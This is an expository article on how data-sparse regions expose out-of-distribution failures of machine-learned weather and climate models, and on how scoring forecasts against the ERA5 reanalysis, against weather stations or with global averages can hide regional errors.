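# What data-sparse regions reveal about out-of-distribution failures of learned weather and climate models

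## Weather observations, reanalysis and learned forecasting models

Weather forecasting needs an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and a rule for moving that state forward in time. For most of the field's history, the rule came from physics. Physics-based models solve equations for the motion, heat and moisture of the air on a global grid. The usual standard is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose single high-resolution forecast is called HRES. In the past few years, learned models have come to rival the IFS and often beat it on standard scores. They use machine learning to fit the rule to decades of past weather instead of solving the equations.

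"Past weather" here means a reanalysis, a reconstruction that blends measurements with a physics-based model. Measurements are few at the poles, over the oceans, and in much of Africa, South Asia and South America, so the reanalysis relies more heavily on the model there. Learned models get most of their training data from the reanalysis, and researchers usually evaluate them against it too. Sparsely observed regions are therefore good places to study where learned models fail and whether the usual tests would detect it.

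### From observations to ERA5

Instruments sample the atmosphere at scattered points, but a forecast model needs a value for every variable in every grid cell. Data assimilation estimates those values. As Bell explains in *Reanalysis methods at ECMWF* (2026), a lecture for the centre's training course, the system starts with a first guess, which is a short model forecast run from the previous estimate. It then calculates what each instrument would have measured if the first guess were right, compares that with the actual measurement, and adjusts the first guess to make the overall misfit as small as possible. The misfit combines a penalty for moving away from the first guess with a penalty for disagreeing with the observations, weighted by the assumed accuracy of the first guess and of the observations. The result is called the analysis, and a short forecast from it provides the next first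 guess.

Suppose the model's forecast for a town, used as the first guess, is 20°C and a thermometer there reads 24°C. If the system gives the first guess three times the weight of the thermometer reading, the analysis is 21°C. Without the thermometer, the analysis stays at 20°C unless a nearby station changes it, because the system also spreads each correction over the surrounding area. Far from any observation, the analysis is almost the same as the model's forecast, including its errors.

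A reanalysis repeats this procedure over past decades with one fixed system. The starting points of archived forecasts are not a good substitute, because ECMWF changes its model once or twice a year and each change can leave a jump in the record. ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026) describes the result as "maps without gaps". ERA5, ECMWF's fifth-generation reanalysis, gives hourly values on a 31 km grid from 1940 to within five days of the present. According to *The ERA5 global reanalysis*, it uses the version of the IFS that was operational in 2016.

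Reanalysis maps have no gaps, but the number of observations behind them varies enormously. By Bell's count, ERA5 uses about 17,000 observations a day for 1940 and 26 million a day for 2021, and most of the satellite data date from 1979 or later. To estimate the uncertainty, ECMWF runs ten coarser copies of the assimilation with slightly altered observations and model steps. The analysis is less certain where the copies differ more, and the differences shrink over the decades as more observations become available.

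An error common to all ten copies would not show up as disagreement between them, and Bell describes one that observations alone did not remove. The IFS ran too cold in the lower stratosphere. The assimilation automatically corrects for biases in satellite instruments, and from 2000 to 2006 that correction treated part of the model's cold bias as satellite bias. Satellite data were plentiful in those years, but there were too few independent measurements to anchor the correction. The problem was about 0.4°C, which is large for a long-term average, and ECMWF issued a corrected version, ERA5.1.

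Even over well-observed Europe, a reanalysis can underestimate the gusts that instruments record. In *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, Hersbach, Bell and colleagues compare ERA5 with its successor, ERA6, for Storm Egon, which crossed the English Channel in January 2017. The strongest observed gust was 40.6 metres per second, compared with 32.7 in ERA5 and 38.7 in ERA6. ERA6 has a 14 km grid, but its first data will not appear until towards the end of 2027.

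Observations also constrain some ERA5 variables better than others. ERA5 takes sea surface temperature and sea ice from external datasets. It assimilates no rainfall data from India, as Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri point out in *MAUSAM* (2025), a study of learned models during the South Asian monsoon. Its rainfall over India is therefore largely an estimate from its physics-based model, constrained by observations of other variables.

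### Where direct measurements are dense and where they are thin

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, sets a minimum standard for weather observations, the Global Basic Observing Network. It requires surface stations on land to be no more than 200 km apart and to report every hour. It also requires upper-air measurements, mostly from balloons. WMO's *Early Warnings for All in Focus* (2025) reports that 9% of WMO members, none of them least developed countries, fully complied in the second quarter of 2025. The surface requirement was met by 29% of members and the upper-air requirement by 12%.

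Coverage is equally poor when measured by stations instead of countries. The Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF) is a UN fund that pays for stations in poor countries. According to SOFF's *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026), 9% of the required surface stations and 13% of the required upper-air stations in least developed countries and small island states report to the standard. Across 39 fragile and conflict-affected states, only seven surface stations report at all. In July 2026, WMO's *SOFF in Action* (2026) still described nearly 90% of the required observations as missing across 77 least developed countries and small island states.

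Africa has the largest gap in weather observations on land. Germany has more reporting surface stations than all of Africa, according to the magazine Eos (2025), and Africa now has less than a third of the stations it once had. War and poverty account for much of the loss. In Rwanda, the number of active stations fell from more than 50 to fewer than 10 during and after the 1994 genocide, and took nearly 15 years to recover. The remaining stations cluster in cities and along roads, so rural areas can go unobserved even in countries with a respectable number of stations. In October 2024, Chad was sending 3% of its required surface observations.

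Data gaps in the Pacific islands often come from stations that exist but do not report. Of the 480 monthly climate reports due from 40 stations between April 2025 and March 2026, 246 arrived, according to a draft count by SPREP, the region's intergovernmental environment agency (*Pacific GCOS Station Reporting from April 2025 to March 2026*, 2026).

Even so, the global trend is upward. WMO counted 18.3% more active surface stations in 2024 than in 2019, and 65.8% more daily surface observations. In the least developed countries, the number of stations that meet the standard rose from 21 to 71 in two years. But much of the growth in observations comes from existing stations reporting more often, which does little for regions without stations.

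Weather balloons carry instruments up through the layer of the atmosphere where weather happens. About 800 stations launched them in the mid-2010s, many twice a day, according to ECMWF's *Global radiosonde network under pressure*. The best-known recent losses were in the United States, a well-observed country. Pillion reported in *NOAA Cuts Weather Balloon Launches Due to Staff Shortages After DOGE Layoffs* (March 2025) that the US agency had reduced its launches. By June, about ten of the 92 US sites were launching less often or not at all. Mass argued in *Will Fewer Balloon Weather Observations Mean Reduced Forecast Skill?* (2025) that the effect on forecast skill would be very small, because balloons now make up a much smaller part of the observing system.

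However, morning balloon launches were missing for months in 2026 over large parts of the central and western United States, until normal launches resumed on 1 November, as Gerard describes in *NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites* (2026). Alaska's longer-running gaps were continuing as far as Gerard knew, and he describes the evidence on whether missing launches harm forecast models as mixed. Mass's argument holds best where aircraft and other instruments surround the missing balloon, and it has little bearing on a place like Bhutan, which is only now building its first upper-air station.

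Over the ocean, surface observations come from ships along their routes and from buoys that drift with the currents. Lindskog, Lavers and colleagues (2026) note in *Drifting buoys data denial studies and impact of field campaign data* that ECMWF's atmospheric assimilation uses only surface pressure from these buoys. The buoys help most in stormy areas where the first guess is uncertain and other observations are few. Aircraft provide some observations of the air above, also along their routes. According to WMO, aircraft reports peaked at more than 850,000 a day around the start of 2020, before the pandemic grounded much of the fleet.

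### What satellites fill in

Satellites cover all of these regions, and WMO credits them with about 80% of forecast skill. Most of them measure temperature and humidity only indirectly, by recording radiation at many wavelengths, each of which comes mainly from a different range of heights. The assimilation adjusts the first guess until it would produce the recorded radiation. Radio occultation, another technique, measures how the atmosphere bends navigation signals travelling from one satellite to another. According to ECMWF's *New observations October 2025*, a list of newly added data, radio occultation mainly benefits temperature and wind around the top of the troposphere, the layer that contains most weather.

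Satellites measure the air less accurately near the ground than higher up. Each wavelength averages over a layer that can be kilometres thick, so a shallow pool of cold air on a still night barely changes the signal. Land also emits radiation, which varies with soil, vegetation and snow. Sea ice in winter has both problems, because its emission changes with its age and snow cover, and the coldest air lies in a thin layer just above it. Instruments that rely on sunlight also record nothing useful there during the polar night.

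Cloud is another obstacle, because thick cloud blocks infrared radiation from below. Microwaves mostly pass through, but rain and large ice particles scatter them. In June 2026 ECMWF began assimilating data from a satellite-borne cloud radar for the first time. The radar, carried by the European-Japanese EarthCARE mission, profiles clouds from top to bottom, but only along a narrow track beneath the satellite.

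A region without weather stations may therefore have a fairly good analysis of the winds and temperatures ten kilometres up, but a much poorer analysis of the temperature near the ground or the rainfall in a valley.

### How a learned model is trained and run

Developers use ERA5 to train models to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for ECMWF's own learned model. AIFS starts from two global states six hours apart, on a grid of about a quarter of a degree with 13 upper-air levels, and predicts the state six hours later. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the squared difference between the prediction and ERA5. It does this 260,000 times, with data from 1979 to 2022.

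A second phase of training prepares AIFS for longer forecasts by feeding the model's output back in as input, at first for one step and eventually for twelve (72 hours). The target in this phase is ECMWF's operational analysis for 2016 to 2022.

AIFS makes a real forecast the same way, except that the outcome is not yet known. It starts from the latest analysis and runs 40 six-hour steps to produce a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor. AIFS therefore depends on the physics-based system even after training, because that system supplies the first guess for the analysis from which AIFS starts. Because the training data end in 2022, a balloon launch lost in 2026 affects the forecast only through that starting state.

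Errors in one forecast step become input for the next. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, the early model FourCastNet became unstable after nine or ten days, with impossible values appearing first over the poles and then spreading around the globe. Training on squared error has the milder side effect of blurring long-range forecasts. Squared error penalizes a misplaced storm twice, once where it was forecast and once where it occurred, so at long range a blurred forecast has a lower expected error. As a result, the models tend to underestimate strong winds and heavy rain.

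The other models that recur in the research are Huawei's Pangu-Weather, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and GenCast, Microsoft's Aurora, a later version of FourCastNet called FourCastNet-SFNO, and Google's NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with learned components. Gupta and colleagues observe that nearly all of them were trained at least partly on ERA5. Some versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were trained further on HRES data, and Aurora was trained on a mix of ERA5 and many other model outputs. A few newer systems learn directly from observations instead of reanalysis.

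ECMWF has run and supported AIFS as a regular, fully operational forecast since 25 February 2025. Forecasters also use other learned models in their daily work. In November 2026, for example, Gerard cited Google DeepMind's forecasts for a developing storm in the Pacific.

### The basic scores

Every score compares a forecast with a reference, which may be a reanalysis, measurements from a weather station or rain gauge, or a satellite product. Each score also applies to a particular lead time, which is how far ahead the forecast is made.

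Root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and reference. If one temperature forecast is 1°C too high and another is 7°C too high, the average squared error is 25 and the RMSE is 5°C. Bias is the average error with its sign, here +4°C. If the second forecast were 7°C too low instead, the RMSE would still be 5°C but the bias would be −3°C. Large errors of opposite sign can therefore cancel to give a small bias, and it is impossible to tell from the RMSE alone whether a model is systematically too warm.

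A skill score compares a forecast's error with that of a simple baseline, such as the long-term average for the date. A common form is one minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the baseline's. If the forecast has an RMSE of 2°C and the long-term average has an RMSE of 4°C, the score is 0.5. A score of zero means the forecast is no better than the baseline, and a negative score means it is worse. The choice of baseline matters a good deal in the tropics, where temperatures vary little from day to day and the long-term average is hard to beat.

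An ensemble is a set of forecasts that start from slightly different states or contain random variations. If 15 of 50 members have rain, the chance of rain is 30%. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades the whole set against what happened, and lower is better:

CRPS = (average distance from members to outcome) − ½ × (average distance between members)

The second average runs over all pairs, including each member paired with itself. Two members at 18°C and 22°C, with an outcome of 20°C, score 2 − 1 = 1. Members at 10°C and 30°C also average 20°C but score 5 because their spread is needlessly wide. For a single forecast, the CRPS is the size of the error.

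### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution"

In machine learning, an out-of-distribution case is one unlike the data a model was trained on. Studies of weather models apply the idea to three situations that can produce quite different failures.

A record-breaking event is more extreme than anything in the training data. If a cyclone is stronger than any in ERA5 since 1979, for instance, a learned model has to extrapolate from weaker ones, even if its training data are accurate. A changed climate is a broader problem because it alters ordinary weather as well as extremes, and relationships that held in the training years, such as the one between sea temperature and rainfall, may change.

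A data-sparse region is out-of-distribution only in a loose sense, because the training set includes it. ERA5 has a value for every grid cell in Chad at every hour, just as it does for Germany, so a learned model trains on plenty of data for Chad. But the values for Chad are less reliable because they draw more on the physics-based model's forecast and less on measurements, and you can't tell this from the numbers alone. More training on the same data would not help, since the model could match ERA5 exactly and still be wrong about the weather.

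These situations can also occur together. When record rain falls on a part of central Africa with no gauges, a poor forecast may come from the rarity of the event, unreliable training data or a bad starting analysis. The size of the error alone is not enough to distinguish these causes.

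## How scoring against a reanalysis can hide errors

If a forecast and the reanalysis used to score it are wrong in the same way, the score doesn't show the error. Forecasters knew about this problem long before learned models, because weather centres commonly score physics-based forecasts against their own analyses. Bowler, Cullen and Piccolo (2015), in *Verification against perturbed analyses and observations*, call this practice dangerous at short lead times. Learned models can share errors with the reanalysis in a second way, because they are also trained on it. How much error a forecast and an analysis share depends on how closely the analysis follows its first guess.

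### The analysis equation

For one variable at one place, data assimilation reduces to a single line:

analysis = first guess + K × (observation − first guess)

K is the weight of the observation, between 0 and 1. If the errors of the first guess and the observation are unbiased and unrelated, the weight that gives the smallest expected squared error is

K = σb² / (σb² + σo²)

where σb is the typical size of the first guess's error (its standard deviation) and σo is that of the observation's.

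If the first guess is −26°C and a thermometer reads −30°C, with σb = 2°C and σo = 1°C, then K is 4/5, or 0.8, and the analysis is −29.2°C. Without the thermometer, the analysis stays at −26°C. If the true air temperature was −30°C, the analysis is 0.8°C too warm with the observation and 4°C too warm without it.

Assimilation requires assumed values for σb and σo. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (Christensen, Barker and colleagues, 2026) gives ERA5's values for temperature two metres above the ground as 1.5°C for the first guess and 2°C for the observation. For a single station at the grid point, that makes K only 0.36, and the analysis in the example would be −27.4°C. The system also discards any observation more than 7.5°C from the first guess. This removes faulty reports, but if the first guess is 8°C too warm on a still winter night, it also removes correct readings.

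Subtracting the true temperature from both sides of the analysis equation shows how much of the first guess's error survives:

analysis error = (1 − K) × first-guess error + K × observation error

At K = 0.8 a fifth of it survives, at K = 0.36 nearly two thirds, and with no observation all of it.

### The error that cancels

Let f be the forecast, a the analysis and t the truth. Nobody knows t, but the difference between forecast and analysis is still the difference between their errors: f − a = (f − t) − (a − t). Squaring this and averaging over many cases, which E stands for, gives

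E[(f − a)²] = E[(f − t)²] + E[(a − t)²] − 2E[(f − t)(a − t)]

The left side is the square of the test's RMSE. The first term on the right is the forecast's true squared error, and the second is the analysis's true squared error. The last term contains the shared error, which is positive when the forecast and analysis tend to err in the same direction at the same time. If the shared error is zero, the forecast looks slightly worse than it is, because the analysis's own error adds to the total. The forecast looks better than it is once the shared error exceeds half the analysis's squared error.

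The simplest case is a first guess scored against the analysis it helped produce. With K = 0.8 and σb = 2°C, the first guess has a true squared error of 4, the analysis has a squared error of 0.8, and the covariance between their errors is also 0.8. The measured squared error is therefore 4 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.8 = 3.2, which gives an RMSE of 1.8°C instead of 2°C. When the weights are ideal, the measured RMSE is √K times the true one, so at K = 0.36 it is only 60% of the true value.

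At K = 0 the reported error is zero. Hotta, Kadowaki and colleagues (2020) point out in *"Twin-analysis" verification*, a presentation from the Japan Meteorological Agency, that a system that assimilates no observations would get a perfect score, because its analysis is its forecast. They also cite the reverse effect, which ECMWF researchers described in 2001. Adding observations to a data-sparse region can raise the reported error there even when the forecasts have improved, because the new observations pull the analysis away from the first guess and shrink the shared error.

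### What a learned model copies from its training data

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model trained on squared error does best by predicting the average outcome for a given input. In training, the outcome is taken from the reanalysis, so the ideal prediction is the average true weather plus the average reanalysis error for that input. A learned model can therefore be expected to copy the predictable part of the reanalysis error and average out the rest.

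A constant bias is entirely predictable. Suppose the analysis is always 4°C too warm, as in the earlier example with no thermometer. One model learns this bias and adds 1°C of random error. Another has no bias but has 2°C of random error.

| Model | RMSE against the analysis | RMSE against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model with the 4°C bias, 1°C random error | 1.0°C | 4.1°C |
| Unbiased model, 2°C random error | 4.5°C | 2.0°C |

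The wrong model scores better by a wide margin. For the learned model, the three terms of the decomposition are 17 + 16 − 32 = 1. Reporting bias alongside RMSE would not reveal the error, because the learned model's bias relative to the analysis is zero. The 4°C figure is illustrative, but researchers have measured warm biases in reanalyses of the Arctic winter.

This reversal happens only if the competing model lacks the bias. The IFS may share it, because an older version of the IFS supplied ERA5's first guesses. If both models were 4°C too warm, their scores would be 1°C and 2°C against the analysis, and 4.1°C and 4.5°C against the truth. Scoring against the analysis would rank them correctly, but it would make a small difference look like a factor of two and make both models seem far more accurate than they are.

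Biegert and colleagues warn that scoring forecasts against the dataset used to train the learned models unfairly favours those models. Their own comparison scores forecasts against ECMWF's operational analysis, from which all the forecasts started, and uses the versions of the learned models meant for operational use. This is fairer to the IFS, but it does not remove the shared error, because the operational analysis also relies on a physics-based first guess where observations are sparse.

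Intermittent errors in a reanalysis are harder for a learned model to copy. Christensen and colleagues found that on about 7% of mornings from 2014 to 2016, ERA5 was several degrees warmer over the Ethiopian Highlands than GraphCast's six-hour forecast. The error was in ERA5, because a cluster of stations there often reports at 09:00 UTC instead of 06:00, and the assimilation compared these later, warmer readings with its 06:00 first guess. The 7.5°C check usually rejected the readings, but sometimes they passed and warmed a large area because few other stations were available to outweigh them.

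Although GraphCast was trained on years of data containing these jumps, it mostly did not reproduce them. On ordinary mornings its forecasts for the region were 0.14°C too warm on average. That is the direction to expect if the model partly averaged in the occasional jumps, but biases of that size were common elsewhere too. On the affected mornings, a test against ERA5 would have counted ERA5's error as GraphCast's. So a learned model can be more accurate than its training data, at least where the errors are intermittent. It is likely to learn a consistent error, such as one from a first guess that is too warm on every calm winter night.

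Other kinds of test may also miss a copied bias. In *What is a realistic forecast?*, Ben-Bouallègue (2026) distinguishes three ways a forecast can be realistic: it can be close to what happened on each occasion, have the right statistics on average, or be compatible with the laws of physics. When the reference is a reanalysis, a model that copies its bias passes the first two tests. The physical test needs no reference, so in principle it could reveal an error in the reanalysis itself, but a night at −26°C instead of −30°C breaks no law of physics. Ben-Bouallègue notes that a forecast identical to the observations would be perfect in all three senses, but also that observations represent the truth imperfectly. A forecast identical to ERA5 would likewise have all of ERA5's errors.

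A reference that is too smooth can also make forecasts look better than they are. In *HealDA*, Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) built a learned system that produces analyses directly from observations. Its humidity analyses contain less fine detail than ERA5's. When they scored several forecast systems against these analyses instead of ERA5, every system, including ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, appeared to gain 12 to 24 hours of lead time for humidity. Much fine detail is unpredictable days ahead, so scoring against a reference without it leaves out errors that no forecast could have avoided. They recommend scoring all systems against the same reference, one that is not the output of a learned model, such as ERA5, an operational analysis or observations. Using ERA5 would avoid the smoothness problem, but models trained on ERA5 may share its errors, and scoring against it would not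 reveal them.

### Estimating the shared error

The decomposition does not give the size of the shared error in practice, because every term on its right-hand side involves the unknown truth. Two experiments with physics-based models have estimated part of this error.

Hotta and colleagues ran two copies of the Japanese assimilation system with the same model and observations, but started them from independent first guesses. They then scored forecasts from one copy against its own analyses and against the other copy's. Any difference between the two scores comes from the choice of reference. Scoring against the copy's own analyses made forecasts look too good for the first day or so for the large-scale pressure pattern in the mid-troposphere, and for three days or more for temperature and humidity lower down. The effect lasted longest where observations were scarce. In one-day forecasts of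 the pressure pattern, the effect was about as large as the benefit of a satellite instrument.

*Spectral analysis of forecast error investigated with an observing system simulation experiment* (2015) used a 13-month run of ECMWF's model as a stand-in for the real atmosphere, so the true state was known. A NASA system with a different forecast model received simulated observations of this artificial weather, at the times and places of real ones. For humidity in the lower atmosphere, scoring one-day forecasts against the system's analysis gave only 25–50% of the true error variance, or an RMSE 50–71% of the true value. Temperature scores were close to the truth after two days, except at small scales, where the analysis had too much detail and the scores overstated the error. Humidity errors at the largest scales were still underestimated after five days.

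Neither experiment measures shared bias. The two Japanese copies use the same model and so have the same biases, and the NASA calculation first removes the long-term averages. This gap is serious for learned models because a learned bias can persist at every lead time, whereas shared random error fades as a forecast drifts away from its starting point.

This fading appears in real forecasts. *Skill of Long-Range Forecasts of Ocean Wave Spectra from the Navy ESPC* (2025) found that wave forecasts 3 and 17 days ahead scored largely the same against the system's own analyses as against satellite measurements, although correlations were consistently higher against the analyses.

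Bowler and colleagues propose correcting for the random part by scoring against an analysis with suitable random errors added. In the example with K = 0.8, the analysis has an error variance of 0.8. Adding noise with that variance raises the reported squared error from 3.2 to the true value of 4. The correction is exact only if the forecast is the first guess itself, the analysis is optimal, and the noise matches the analysis's real uncertainty. ERA5's ten coarser copies could supply the noise, but Christensen and colleagues found that at Addis Ababa the spread of these copies was only about half the typical difference between GraphCast and ERA5.

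Another approach is to compare analyses from different centres. *Estimating analysis error statistics using the TIGGE database* (Hamill, 2013) compared a year of analyses from five centres and found very large random and systematic differences for many common variables. Where analyses disagree, at least one must be wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy because the analyses may share observations, methods and biases. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues make this point about ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis. The differences between those two probably understate ERA5's true error.

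### Station measurements have errors too

Weather stations can serve as an alternative reference that does not depend on any forecast model. But *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* (2023), a review of how researchers judge the value of observations, cautions that measurements can have larger random and systematic errors than an analysis.

Part of this is instrument error, but often the larger part is representativeness error, the mismatch between a measurement at one point and the average over a model grid cell. An ERA5 cell is 31 km across and may contain a ridge, a lake and a town, while the thermometer stands in one valley. Weather balloons have a similar problem. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (Vandal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a balloon can drift more than 50 km during its ascent,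 although datasets often treat its readings as a vertical column above the launch site.

If these errors are unrelated to the forecast's, their squares add to the measured squared error. Suppose a forecast of the grid-cell average has a true RMSE of 1.5°C, the thermometer has an error of 0.3°C, and the mismatch is typically 2°C. The reported RMSE is √(2.25 + 0.09 + 4), or 2.5°C. In *Machine Learning in NWP*, a presentation on ECMWF's forecast evaluation, Magnusson (2025) likewise attributes the short-range temperature error at European stations to a mixture of forecast error, bias and representativeness error.

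The extra error also makes models look more alike. True RMSEs of 1.0°C and 1.5°C differ by 50%, but with 2°C of representativeness error they become 2.2°C and 2.5°C, a difference of 12%. If the mismatch is random, the better model still scores better given enough cases, but a systematic mismatch can change the ranking. For example, under ERA5's standard height correction of 4.5°C per kilometre, a station 400 m below the average height of its grid cell should be 1.8°C warmer than the cell. On a still night when cold air collects in the valley, the station may be colder than the cell, and a model with a cold bias could score best there.

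If evaluators knew the size of the station error, they could subtract its square from the score, but Bowler and colleagues point out that it is often poorly known. They add that stations are not always fully independent of the forecast. A thermometer that reads too warm every day warms the analysis that the forecast starts from, and then makes the resulting forecast look accurate. Whether representativeness error counts as forecast error also depends on who is using the forecast, since a farmer beside the station experiences the full 2.5°C.

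### Triple collocation

Triple collocation estimates the errors of three datasets when none of them is the truth. It compares them in pairs at the same places and times, usually after adjusting for constant offsets and differences in scale. If their remaining errors are independent, the mean squared difference between two datasets is the sum of their error variances. Three pairs give three equations for three unknowns. For datasets 1, 2 and 3, with D₁₂ as the mean squared difference between the first two, the solution for the first is

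error variance of dataset 1 = ½ (D₁₂ + D₁₃ − D₂₃)

Suppose a learned forecast, the reanalysis used to train it, and a station have true error variances of 4, 2.25 and 1. If their errors are independent, the mean squared differences are 6.25 between forecast and reanalysis, 5 between forecast and station, and 3.25 between reanalysis and station. Half of 6.25 + 5 − 3.25 is 4, the forecast's true error variance.

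Now let the forecast and the reanalysis share some of their error, with a covariance c (the average product of their remaining errors). The squared difference between them falls by 2c, and the other two stay the same. The estimated error variance of the forecast is therefore too small by exactly c. So is that of the reanalysis, while that of the station is too large by c. With a correlation of 0.6 between the two errors, c is 1.8:

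| Dataset | True error (standard deviation) | Triple-collocation estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learned forecast | 2.0°C | 1.5°C |
| Reanalysis | 1.5°C | 0.7°C |
| Station | 1.0°C | 1.7°C |

The station goes from most accurate to least accurate. With a higher correlation, the estimated variance of the reanalysis would turn negative. *A new approach to the assessment of stochastic errors* (2013), an astronomy paper that uses the same equations, describes negative variances as a common result of correlated data. They are a useful warning, but the table shows that estimates can be badly wrong and still look plausible. A constant bias shared by the forecast and the reanalysis is even harder to detect, because the initial adjustment removes it. The averages would show that the station differs from the other two, but not which of them is right.

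The remedy is to choose datasets with separate origins. Vandal and colleagues use triple collocation to test wind estimates from satellite images. They leave ERA5 out of the comparison because it has already assimilated the balloon and satellite winds that it would be compared with. For a learned forecast, the other two datasets should ideally be measurements that the reanalysis did not use, but data-sparse regions have few of these.

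### How a global average hides a region

Even with a perfect reference, a global score can hide a regional failure. Evaluators normally weight each grid cell's squared error by the cell's area, and the region north of 70°N covers (1 − sin 70°)/2, or 3%, of the globe. Suppose a model has the same RMSE everywhere, and then its RMSE doubles in that region. The squared error there quadruples, so the global mean squared error becomes 0.97 + 0.03 × 4 = 1.09 times its old value, and the global RMSE rises by about 4%. A 5% reduction in RMSE elsewhere would hide this increase.

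Smaller regions affect the global score even less. Chad covers about 0.25% of the globe, so doubling the RMSE there would raise the global RMSE by about 0.4%.

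## Regional scores against reanalysis and against weather stations

Scoring each region separately should reveal regional failures that are lost in a global average. Several groups have done this, and their results seem to conflict. Against the ERA5 reanalysis, learned models have larger errors in rich countries than in poor ones at lead times of two days or more. Against weather stations, their errors in India are well above their errors against ERA5, and their errors in Africa are reportedly about twice those typical of Europe.

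Much of the disagreement among regional scores comes from how the scores are calculated. Raw error tends to be larger where the weather varies more, and station scores include representativeness error.

### Errors against ERA5 by country and income

*SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) compares six learned models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, NeuralGCM, FuXi, Spherical CNN and an early model by Ryan Keisler. It scores archived forecasts from 2020, a year none of the models had trained on, against ERA5. It covers two variables, the temperature about 1.5 km above sea level and a measure of the pressure pattern about 5.5 km up. The paper groups grid cells by country, UN subregion, World Bank income group, and land or water, and calculates a separate RMSE for each group.

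At 12 hours, four of the six models had their largest temperature errors in low-income countries, but the gap between the best and worst income groups was only 0.05–0.08°C across the six models. By 48 hours, errors instead rose with income in every model, and by ten days the gap had grown to 1.6–2.1°C. Masi and Balestriero describe this as a growing bias against high-income countries.

Land and water differed much less. The temperature gap between them stayed below 0.14°C at every lead time.

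These scores mostly describe large-scale weather. The grid cells are 1.5° across, or about 167 km at the equator, and Rwanda is smaller than one cell. A cell counts towards every country it touches, so a small country's score partly reflects its neighbours. In the Ethiopian Highlands, the lower of the two levels is underground, so ERA5's values there are extrapolated. The comparison leaves out near-surface temperature and rainfall, the variables most affected by missing stations.

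### Raw error and skill

Masi and Balestriero did not test why the order reverses. A likely explanation is that temperature and pressure vary less from day to day in the tropics, where most low-income countries lie. As lead time increases, a forecast becomes less correlated with the actual weather, and its error approaches a ceiling set by local variability. If the temperature on a given date typically differs from its long-term average by 2°C, even a forecast with no skill will rarely be far off.

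The table below illustrates this with a temperate country, where the typical departure is 4.5°C, and a tropical one, where it is 1.8°C. The numbers are invented, but the gaps between the two RMSEs are close to those in SAFE. Skill is one minus the ratio of the RMSE to the typical departure.

| Lead time | RMSE, temperate | RMSE, tropical | Skill, temperate | Skill, tropical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
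| 12 hours | 0.60°C | 0.66°C | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| 2 days | 1.00°C | 0.90°C | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 10 days | 3.60°C | 1.60°C | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The tropical country has the lower RMSE from two days on, but the temperate country has the more skilful forecast throughout.

Studies that use relative measures find this kind of pattern in real forecasts. *Where Is Weather Predictable and Which Models Get It Right?* (Puthiyaveettil, Beck and Ma, 2026) maps the correlation between three-day forecasts and the actual weather, using the best model at each location. The correlation was highest in the middle and high latitudes for temperature and wind, and markedly lower in the tropics for rainfall. ForecastWatch, a company that assesses commercial forecasts, reports that forecasts are better overall in the tropics, but that they improve most on assuming today's weather will continue in a corridor from near St.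 Louis to Quebec and New Brunswick.

Tropical weather is harder to predict than mid-latitude weather, so low skill in the tropics is not enough to show that missing observations are the cause. Keane (2025), in *Mid-Latitude Versus Tropical Scales of Predictability and Their Implications*, explains that rotating weather systems thousands of kilometres wide dominate the mid-latitudes, and models can predict them usefully for a week or two. Tropical weather consists mainly of storms tens of kilometres wide, which develop within hours and are mostly unpredictable in detail.

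Fast-growing storms could also explain why low-income countries had the worst scores at 12 hours, before the larger mid-latitude errors had time to develop. But shared error artificially improves short-range scores most where observations are sparse, so the true gap at 12 hours may be wider than 0.08°C.

SAFE also ranks models by how evenly their errors are spread, and a perfectly fair model would have the same RMSE everywhere. That target is questionable because the weather varies more in some places than in others. Even a forecast that always gave the long-term average would have a higher RMSE where the weather varies more.

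The measure can also favor blurred forecasts. If a forecast varies realistically but has lost all connection with the weather, its RMSE is √2 times the typical departure from the long-term average. That gives 6.4°C in the temperate country and 2.5°C in the tropical one. Forecasting the long-term average instead lowers the RMSEs to 4.5°C and 1.8°C, and shrinks the gap between the countries from 3.8°C to 2.7°C.

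This may partly explain why FuXi had the most even errors from about a week ahead. *RealBench* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2025 weather and found that FuXi's ten-day temperature forecasts had an RMSE of 2.31°C against ERA5, compared with 2.60°C for AIFS. Yet FuXi detected only 28% of heatwaves ten days ahead, compared with 40% for AIFS, and about two thirds of the heatwaves each model predicted were false alarms. The paper attributes the loss of skill for heatwaves at long range to smoothing.

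### Physics-based forecasts are unequal too

Weather forecasts were less accurate in poor countries than in rich ones before learned models existed. Linsenmeier and Shrader's *Global inequalities in weather forecasts* studied temperature forecasts from physics-based models and found that a seven-day forecast in a high-income country is, on average, more accurate than a one-day forecast in a low-income country. Forecasts have improved steadily since 1985, but the gap has persisted.

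They attribute it partly to the weather being harder to predict in some regions and partly to poorer countries having sparser observing networks. Low-income countries also appear to have less capacity to issue official local forecasts.

This is hard to reconcile with raw errors like those in SAFE, where seven-day temperature errors are more than 1°C larger in high-income countries than in low-income ones. Both results could hold if accuracy is measured as error relative to local variability, or if forecasts near the ground behave differently from those higher up.

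Comparing two models at the same grid point removes much of this difficulty, because both are forecasting the same weather. Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti (2025), in *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?*, counted the grid points where AIFS had a lower temperature RMSE than the IFS in summer 2025. In the northern mid-latitudes, AIFS had the lower error at roughly 60–80% of points, depending on the lead time and type of area. Its advantage was more widespread over flat land than over mountains. Income and urban cover had weaker effects, which seemed to reflect performance over land in general.

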